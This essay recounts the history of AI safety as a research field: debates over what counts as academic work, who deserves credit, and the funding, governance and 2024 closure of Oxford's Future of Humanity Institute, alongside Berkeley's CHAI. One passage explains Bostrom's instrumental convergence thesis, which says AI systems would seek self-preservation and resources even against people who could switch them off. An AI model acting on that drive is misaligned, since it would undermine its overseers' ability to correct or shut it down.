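# Hybrid institutions and shared credit between academics and outsiders in AI safety

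## What makes AI safety research academic?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its best-known branch is alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers work at universities, nonprofits and companies, and a few work alone. Several of the places that produced the field's early results don't fit neatly into these categories. Some were university centres funded largely by donors, and some influential papers had authors from both universities and companies. People in the field disagree about who should get the credit for this work.

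Celia Ford wrote in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 essay in Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, that alignment "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky", who founded a nonprofit on the subject in 2000. Her main evidence is that many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew them in. In her account, academics acted as intermediaries. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a paperclip-maximising machine in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Until recently, most other academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal whom Ford interviewed.

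In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that the usual head counts of the field leave out university researchers who work on neighbouring problems, such as making systems robust to noise or making their inner workings visible. He listed ideas that he considered mainstream academic work relevant to alignment, including AIXI (2000), a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and inverse reinforcement learning (2004 onwards), a family of methods that infer a goal from observed behaviour.

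Ford describes where the worry came from and Leech describes where usable methods came from, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Other scholars reject both starting points and look further back. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and argued that attention to existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) has "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering work on reliable systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise traces the field to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering.

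The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh shows that a large body of engineering work exists, but its search method makes it weak evidence of how much outsiders contributed. They searched two databases of indexed literature for machine-learning papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", then followed citations to add some influential preprints. They left out the web forums where much alignment work first appears, which they list as a limitation.

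### The organisations

The nonprofit in Ford's account is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's staff describe it as a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, that began with technical alignment research and building up the field. LessWrong is a public web forum on reasoning and AI risk where many alignment researchers post their findings, sometimes before or instead of publishing them elsewhere.

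Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible by choosing tractable problems where money has a large effect. It started with causes such as malaria nets and now ranks AI among its main concerns. The best-known funder with ties to the movement is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It belongs to the closed circles that Ford criticizes in her essay, and it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the essay, as she discloses.

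Three university centres appear in any history of AI safety. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies threats to human survival, including AI. All three are hybrid centres, meaning university research units that draw their money, aims or staff largely from outside the university's ordinary system.

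Writers disagree on how to classify such places. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, groups CHAI with nonprofits such as FAR AI in a single row of "institutes". To avoid counting anyone twice, Leech assigns FHI to what he calls "EA safety", together with MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Later in the same post, however, he names FHI and CHAI as the most prominent academic institutions in the area, so FHI appears on both sides of his comparison.

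### Five criteria of academic status

"Academic" can refer to at least five things. It can mean that the author works at a university, or that the funding comes from ordinary academic sources such as university budgets and public research councils. It can mean that the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. It can mean that the author has a scholar's training, usually a doctorate. Or it can mean that scholars at a university, rather than donors or managers, control hiring and research aims. In an established field such as chemistry, work that is academic in one of these senses is usually academic in the others, but AI safety research is often academic in only some of them.

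Krueger is a professor, but in 2023 he published an account on LessWrong, without peer review, of why AI safety researchers outside universities avoid academic venues. The reasons they gave him included that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to and that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers. His account counts as academic by its author's employer but not by its venue. For a paper with many authors, the employer test may not give a single answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which is about a field that tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, has authors from MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University, the nonprofits Apollo Research and METR, and Google DeepMind.

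Academic researchers can also have funders outside academia. Between January 2024 and Ford's essay, Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI, and universities were among the recipients. A professor on such a grant has an academic employer and a philanthropic funder (a private donor or foundation that pays for research). Public funding does not clearly distinguish academic research either, since *Math for AI safety* recommends the UK government's AI Security Institute in the same list of grantmakers as Coefficient Giving.

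Peer-reviewed venues accept plenty of work by people with no university post. For example, a team at OpenAI wrote the paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh single out as a highly cited contribution. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it in 2022. Venue is also a weaker sign of academic work in machine learning than in most sciences, because university researchers post preprints too. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, told Ford that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

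Outsiders meet the training criterion most often, since many of them hold or are finishing doctorates. Leech was a PhD student when he wrote his defence of academic research, which he published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The MATS programme now offers a route into research without a doctorate. It pairs newcomers with mentors for a first project and is funded largely by donors close to effective altruism. Ford reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. One co-author of the interpretability paper lists MATS as his affiliation, alongside colleagues from MIT and Harvard.

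Control is the hardest of the five to see from outside. A company scientist may have a doctorate and a conference paper, but communications staff may have decided whether that paper could come out. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Ford that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke on the record, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he doubted that the same would hold now.

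Donors can also steer university research, and how much they do depends on the form of the gift, even when the donor and the university are the same. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that urges the field to move closer to universities, argued that a donor who funds a particular professor's project can judge that project on its merits. If the donor instead endows a chair in AI safety, the commenter suspected, the university will let its professors carry on with their existing work and mention "AI safety" in the press release.

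People arguing about credit often switch between these criteria without saying so. Leech's list of academic ideas includes adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs designed to fool it. He dates the idea to 2015, and the standard paper from that year, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, came from Google. The paper is academic by venue and style of work, but it is outsider work by employer if an outsider is anyone who works on AI safety without a university post, whether at a nonprofit, at a company or alone.

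### Priority, development and uptake

"Credit", like "academic", is ambiguous. It can be for stating an idea first (priority), making it precise enough to prove or test (development), or getting other people to use it (uptake), and the three can belong to different people.

Two short histories of AI safety roughly agree on how the field developed but differ on who started it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical agenda. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) credits Bostrom alone with first articulating alignment as an agenda of its own, citing work from 2011 and 2014. He credits Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in 2015, and the *Concrete Problems* team in 2016, with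 elaborating it.

Navaie's dates look late even for Bostrom, whose paperclip paper appeared in 2003. A likely explanation is that scholars cite what is easy to cite, and a university press book is easier to cite than a decade of web essays. A history built from reference lists will therefore tend to give outsiders less credit for being first than they earned. Testimony from people whom those essays recruited has the opposite bias. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls MIRI "influential in AI safety's development as a research field". That is a claim about influence, so someone who thinks Bostrom came first could accept it too.

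Technical work on existential risk from AI lagged well behind the first statements of the ideas. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length. They noted that there was already a large volume of thinking on the subject, but that much of it was informal or non-technical. By that description, outsiders and philosophers had stated many ideas by 2020 that nobody had yet made precise.

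Whether universities had been developing the field in the meantime depends on how much researchers' intentions matter. Alignment researchers now use inverse reinforcement learning, whatever its inventors intended. Most people who work on robustness are trying to make today's products work. One reply to Leech identified intention as the main point of disagreement, arguing that alignment probably needs focused attention and that research with other aims will seldom help with its core problems. Leech partly conceded this, writing that how often scientists solve problems by accident deserved its own post and that his argument relied on a guess about how much ordinary and alignment research overlap.

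Uptake is easier to measure, though the one good figure is lower than insiders might expect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the field's basic concepts, which is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and whoever deserves credit for spreading the general concern among these experts did not necessarily spread the concept.

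Who gets credit for progress in interpretability can depend on how broadly the field is defined. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one reader suggested that the effective altruism and LessWrong communities are better at stating the right problem, and academics are better at solving it once it is defined. Another reader answered that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress came from Chris Olah and his collaborators at two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The response was to consider interpretability in general, where universities produced SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for explaining a model's predictions.

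*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains why both sides can feel sure of themselves. It distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a causal claim, while the broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural: one refers to a particular movement, and the other has expanded to cover the entire field. University researchers in language processing were studying model internals before a separate mechanistic community formed. According to Ford, some of them now complain that newcomers "reinvent" existing methods. Their complaint is about who developed the methods first, and pointing to Anthropic's recent progress does not answer it.

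### What depends on the answer

AI safety research is academic partly because of the jobs its researchers hold. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires the trust of existing members, which people earn by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Ford that it is far easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A professor's publication record may count for little here. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that academics mostly read papers that are at least available as preprints, so a forum reputation is just as hard to carry into academia. The same post suggests that a doctorate may become more worthwhile as universities open up to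 alignment, or less so, because more people will then be doing academic-style work.

The definition of AI safety research also affects funding. Effective altruists favour neglected problems, and part of their case for AI safety was that hardly anyone worked on it. Leech quotes a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, that fewer than 100 people did. If neighbouring university research counts, the field is less neglected than that, and an extra dollar may do less good. Leech did not think this changed the overall priority, because far more is spent on making AI more capable than on both kinds of research, but it could still change which projects a donor picks. Ford describes US federal agencies' appetite for alignment research as limited, which pushes researchers towards the donors whose money makes their work look less academic.

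Academic standing also affects whom governments and journalists treat as experts. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that academia is how the world tells "knowledge from quackery", and Ford cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of American adults trusted scientists to act in the public's interest. Researchers with a university affiliation benefit from some of that trust, but governments do not always require one. When Ford wrote the essay, the head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was Paul Christiano, who had come from OpenAI and his own nonprofit.

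Readers trust academic work because they believe other scholars have checked it. Navaie recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include universalism and organised scepticism. Universalism puts method above authority, so an author's employer should not matter in judging whether a claim is true. Under organised scepticism, it should matter whether anyone independent has tested the claim. In Navaie's early results, none of the ten published alignment papers he coded cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers and one coder are too few to establish the rate, and his confidence interval runs up to 27.8%. But if the ten are even roughly typical, readers who take the word "academic" as a sign of independent checking are relying on something that alignment papers rarely report.

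## How was the Future of Humanity Institute both an Oxford institute and a donor-funded project?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy that studied large questions about humanity's future, including whether advanced AI might end it. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted nineteen years. Oxford employed the staff, and the faculty had a say in appointments and administered the grants. Donors supplied most of the money, and Bostrom and his colleagues chose most of the research topics.

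The fullest history of the institute is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg joined in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. He calls his account an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's research repository files it under the Philosophy Faculty, whose conduct Sandberg criticises, and lists the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as publisher.

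*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2024 magazine article by the journalist Tom Ough, is an independent account that includes complaints from both sides. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement. Most of what is public about the faculty's grievances therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

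### The money

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, planned to fund research at Oxford. He made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. The money came through a new unit of the university, the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School.

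Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 FHI received 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. He also names several grants that this breakdown doesn't include.

| Dates | Source | Amount | In the 2005–2016 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | European Union, for the ENHANCE project on human enhancement | Not given | No |
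| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | Yes |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School's Future of Technology programme | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | Yes |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Yes |
| Before 2016 | Individual donors | £760,000 | Yes |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk | $1.8m | No |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m | No |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | No (later) |
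| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | No (later) |

The Martin School's 60% began as Martin's gift, though it looks like ordinary university money. All the money in the split originally came from philanthropists or a company. The university still had some influence over the Martin money, because the School, under its director, Ian Goldin, pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change anything outside academia. Martin also took a personal interest in FHI's work and argued for it when he visited Oxford.

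The Oxford Martin School says on a short web page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, that its direct funding stopped in 2012, but Sandberg counts School money up to 2014. The most likely reason for the difference is that the School regarded the Future of Technology programme as a separate project that employed FHI people.

The 60/20/20 split leaves out some large grants. Sandberg counts about £4.4 million over eleven years. The Future of Life Institute's $1.8 million cannot be part of that total, since it would have pushed the private donors' share well above 20%. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy directs, also lists a grant to FHI from September 2016, the last year of the split. The two European grants came from public research funders, the usual source of academics' money. With those two grants included, FHI looks somewhat more like a normal university group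 than it does from the split alone.

Public money could also limit FHI's freedom. Sandberg recalls delivering what the grant required for ENHANCE, FHI's first big project, while protecting time for the questions that interested the staff more. He quotes a LessWrong comment from FHI's side, which similarly complained that without enough unrestricted private money, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work to earn them. Amlin's money had conditions too. It paid for research into whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could cause many of them to fail at once. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another Oxford group.

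Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) made FHI far easier to fund. Its most important donor became Open Philanthropy, whose 2018 award was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The headline figure of £13.3 million was a maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) describes awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, with $12,250,810 (roughly £9.5 million at the time) committed and the rest conditional on successful hiring. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity and AI governance. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* adds that the money would pay for the studies of up to eight graduate students.

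FHI never spent a large part of this money, according to Sandberg. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and the hiring freezes that followed. He does not say how much went unspent. The funder may never have released some of it, because the release depended on hiring.

### What the university controlled

FHI's director could not hire whomever he liked. Members of the Faculty of Philosophy assessed Sandberg at his interview in July 2005. He writes that in the early years appointment panels included outside faculty members, so some recruits had to be people whose work other academics would understand. Senior appointments from outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". In Sandberg's view, the preference for conventional academic careers also stopped FHI from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups.

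These rules would probably have made it hard for an outsider such as the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to get a job at FHI, though he could speak at an FHI conference or publish with its director.

The university's expectations also affected what FHI published. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper research. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done to satisfy grants. Staff had no teaching duties, and the pressure to publish traditionally eased as funding with fewer restrictions arrived. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued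 "cool ideas that could improve the world".

FHI also used university rules for its own purposes. Dismissing a permanent employee at Oxford was nearly impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this allowed it to take chances on unusual people. The short contracts also meant that the faculty could later end the institute by letting them run out.

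Even after a donor agreed to give money, FHI could not always use it. Staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered to pay for worldwide forecasts that could have warned of a second wave. He said the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the project never expanded.

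The faculty had its own complaints. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who later helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These offences were small, but FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Bostrom raised that mismatch in a statement reproduced by the Oxford Times. The faculty was responsible for the staffing and accounts of an organisation whose subject matter it had little reason to follow.

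Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and kept an informal structure after it had become too big for one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its training programme, made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The two sides' accounts are compatible, since slow administration gave FHI reasons to avoid the rules, and avoiding them gave the faculty reasons to supervise it more closely.

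### The freeze and the closure

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising, though the university allowed some appointments after negotiation. Some funding also continued. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars in 2021. A third-party copy of the funder's records, Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*, shows another $400,000 in November 2021, sent through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside Oxford. If that entry is right, a donor was helping to pay a university institute's running costs without going through the university.

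FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute. Former staff told Ough that the request was badly received. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left, the headcount was back to its 2017 level. Senior staff looked for another home for the institute. They considered joining an Oxford college, held talks with the physics faculty and discussed leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection.

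In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere, and he returned to work. The affair damaged FHI's reputation, but it did not cause the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, one of its researchers, had found out in March, when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. In its closing statement, the institute attributed its end to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

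Oxford's public statements explain very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after such a review. In the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, whose headline quotes the critic Émile Torres, a spokesperson instead called the decision difficult and thanked the research team for an important contribution. Neither statement mentions money, the email or the quality of the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

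Two facts suggest that the faculty did not object to the subject itself. The Global Priorities Institute, another young centre concerned with large questions about the future, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough wrote his article. He describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Ough (2025) also notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab within four months of closing FHI. The new lab was also part of the Faculty of Philosophy and promised big-picture thinking about AI, but its staff were entirely different. Ough assumes that Oxford designed it as a replacement. This is a guess, but it fits the university's remark that its other researchers would probably continue FHI's line of work.

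Some former insiders doubt the quality of FHI's work. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was "of low quality" and might even have harmed efforts to understand global risk. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers rather than looking at the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, thought FHI's years of research compared well with what more famous commentators had written on the subject. Oxford took no public position on the quality of the research when it closed the institute.

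### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

In November 2006 FHI started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, on how to reason well and think about the future. It later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economics professor and FHI research associate. Yudkowsky was one of the blog's main early writers, and his posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong when it opened in 2009.

LessWrong, the forum that researchers now treat as the typical outsider venue, grew out of a blog started at FHI, an Oxford institute. Sandberg fairly calls the blog a "seed" for LessWrong. Ough goes further, writing that FHI staff helped create the rationalist community, the movement that formed around the two sites. FHI can claim credit for starting the blog and giving it an audience, but credit for the arguments on it belongs to the people who made them, including Yudkowsky, who had no university post.

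In the 1990s, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. Members were discussing ideas about machine intelligence on the community's mailing list years before FHI existed, so it is hard to say whether a particular idea began at Oxford or outside it.

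### Yudkowsky in a university press book

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a long-standing FHI associate, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. It collected essays on dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on artificial intelligence. He also spoke at FHI's conference on the same theme that year.

Yudkowsky's chapter counts as academic because of where it was published, but its author worked for the nonprofit now called MIRI. He was also an outsider by training, having left high school and taught himself. He deserves credit for the content, but Sandberg reasonably counts the book among FHI's main early achievements, since its editors put an idea from outside the university into a form that scholars could cite. The conference also helped turn scattered authors into an academic community.

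Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in a university press book in 2008, yet Navaie's history begins with Bostrom's work from 2011. The difficulty of citing web essays therefore cannot be the only reason histories of the field overlook outsiders. Bostrom's position at Oxford may also have mattered, or *Superintelligence* may have become so famous that it overshadowed earlier work.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas seem to have entered academia earlier, with the Oxford volume, though Ough dates their entry to this chapter.

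### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, set out two claims that became standard in arguments about AI risk. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a goal, could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could be far better at planning than any human and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

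The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, which few experts in Field's survey recognised. It predicts that machines with different goals will share some sub-goals, because certain things are useful for nearly any purpose. A machine that has stopped running cannot make paperclips or cure diseases, so a machine with either goal has a reason to keep itself running. Both would also have a use for more resources.

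The theses support different parts of the argument for AI risk. Orthogonality removes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. Instrumental convergence explains why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might still come into conflict with people, who could switch it off or who need the same resources. How strong the conflict would be depends on how capable the system is and how single-mindedly it pursues its goal.

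Sandberg is careful about who originated these ideas, writing that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community" and giving the two theses as examples. Steve Omohundro, a researcher outside a university, had already argued in a 2008 publication that AI systems would develop basic drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom therefore mainly developed the ideas, by naming the claims, defining their terms and putting them in a form that philosophers could criticize. "Formalized" is slightly strong, since his paper argues in prose, without proofs or experiments. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's technical researchers, published a longer defence of orthogonality, alongside his work on how to shut AI systems down safely.

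Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg claims too much for the institute. His list of concepts "originally invented at FHI" includes existential risk and astronomical waste. The second is Bostrom's argument that delays in settling the universe mean the loss of an enormous number of potential lives, and that reducing existential risk matters even more. Bostrom published the founding papers on these subjects in 2002 and 2003, before the institute existed, and FHI's closing statement marks both as "pre-FHI". Sandberg does acknowledge, though, that FHI was often one of several early actors on a topic, and that associates elsewhere frequently did most of the work of building a field.

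### The AI governance team leaves Oxford

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that could guide AI's development. He published a research agenda the following year, and the programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university and became a separate organisation, which is now a nonprofit called the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. The timing supports his account, because the freeze on hiring and fundraising had begun the year before.

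The team's research stopped being academic by the employer test when the team left Oxford. It also moved further from the university by the test of control, since no faculty could now veto an appointment. But the team kept its subject and many of its people, and it had already relied on donors at Oxford, where Open Philanthropy's 2018 award set aside money for it. A count of AI safety papers by institution would still show Oxford's output falling in 2021 and a nonprofit's rising, even if the same people had written the same papers.

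The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still share some of the credit for their work. A May 2021 report by Ben Garfinkel on cryptographic technologies names both organisations and the University of Oxford. In 2022, after the two had separated, GovAI, a nonprofit, published a study by Toby Ord of what the development of the atomic bomb could teach people who govern AI. Ord was still employed by Oxford at FHI, which lists the study among its key papers.

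## How do the centres at Berkeley and Cambridge differ from Oxford's?

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more senior founder than Oxford's FHI. When Stuart Russell opened CHAI in 2016, he had been at Berkeley for about thirty years, held an endowed chair in engineering, had chaired his department and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he asked for the money that started FHI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge falls somewhere between the two, because eminent professors helped to found it but researchers on grants do most of its work. CHAI and CSER are still open, unlike FHI.

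### A centre inside computer science

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI's launch with $5,555,550 over five years. Most of its published reasons concern the growth of the field rather than any particular result. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and to let people already working on it spend more time on it. It also wanted AI safety to become an accepted part of machine learning, and thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

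Open Philanthropy knew of no "comparably senior, mainstream academic" more focused than Russell on the risks that worried it. It was therefore paying for his academic standing as well as for research. Berkeley staff reviewed the statement before publication, so it gives the reasons that both sides were willing to make public.

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) lists the first two as funders of the centre, but Open Philanthropy describes all three as support for Russell's own research and his students, with most of the money already committed or soon to be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without much more funding. He had also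 applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That bid probably failed, since Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that gifts from independent donors supported CHAI, and described an October 2022 workshop as its first with government funding.

The launch grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, well short of what Russell thought the centre could use. He had estimated $1.5 million to $2 million for the first year and roughly $7 million a year later. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The large renewal came in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives it as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy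 gives the same total and says it updated the figure in April 2024. Greater funding does not explain why CHAI outlasted FHI, since FHI's 2018 award was larger and covered only three years.

Some of CHAI's staff and equipment came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit outside the university. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 for its work with CHAI, including a year of support for machine-learning researchers BERI had hired. Another grant, of $1,126,160, was for a computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to help run it. Open Philanthropy later gave $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. BERI also employs Russell's assistant, who works at CHAI, according to CHAI's *Our People*. By the employer test, CHAI is therefore not wholly academic. The arrangement presumably spares Berkeley from handling some of the kinds of small purchases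 and short appointments that FHI struggled to get through Oxford's administration.

The professors, however, have ordinary university jobs. Russell's founding collaborators included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Each already had a post in computer science or psychology. Griffiths has since moved to Princeton and remains on CHAI's faculty list. A CHAI affiliation lets professors collaborate and sometimes brings money for students, but their salaries don't depend on the centre.

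CHAI's students earn the same doctorates as other Berkeley students. According to her entry, anyone who wants to work with Emma Pierson, one of the newer faculty members, should apply to Berkeley and name her in the application. Russell reports that in the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers and four of them finished their doctorates. Two of the four stayed in academia, one as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and the other as a postdoc at Berkeley. The other two went straight to employers outside academia, one to DeepMind and the other, Adam Gleave, to his nonprofit, FAR AI.

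### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

One of CHAI's main lines of research grew out of an idea Russell worked on well before the centre existed. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score, called the reward. A programmer has to specify the reward, and if it is slightly wrong, a capable machine may do something nobody wanted. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which reverses the problem by inferring the reward a person is pursuing from a record of their behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is the best available.

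Too many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, fits anything a person might do, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour, then preferred those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The difficulty has lasted, and Russell's list of CHAI's publications for 2023 includes a paper on "partial identifiability" in reward learning, meaning how far the evidence can narrow down the reward. In his defence of academic research, Leech dated inverse reinforcement learning to 2004, four years too late. He may have had in mind a well-known paper by Abbeel and Ng from that year on learning tasks from demonstrations.

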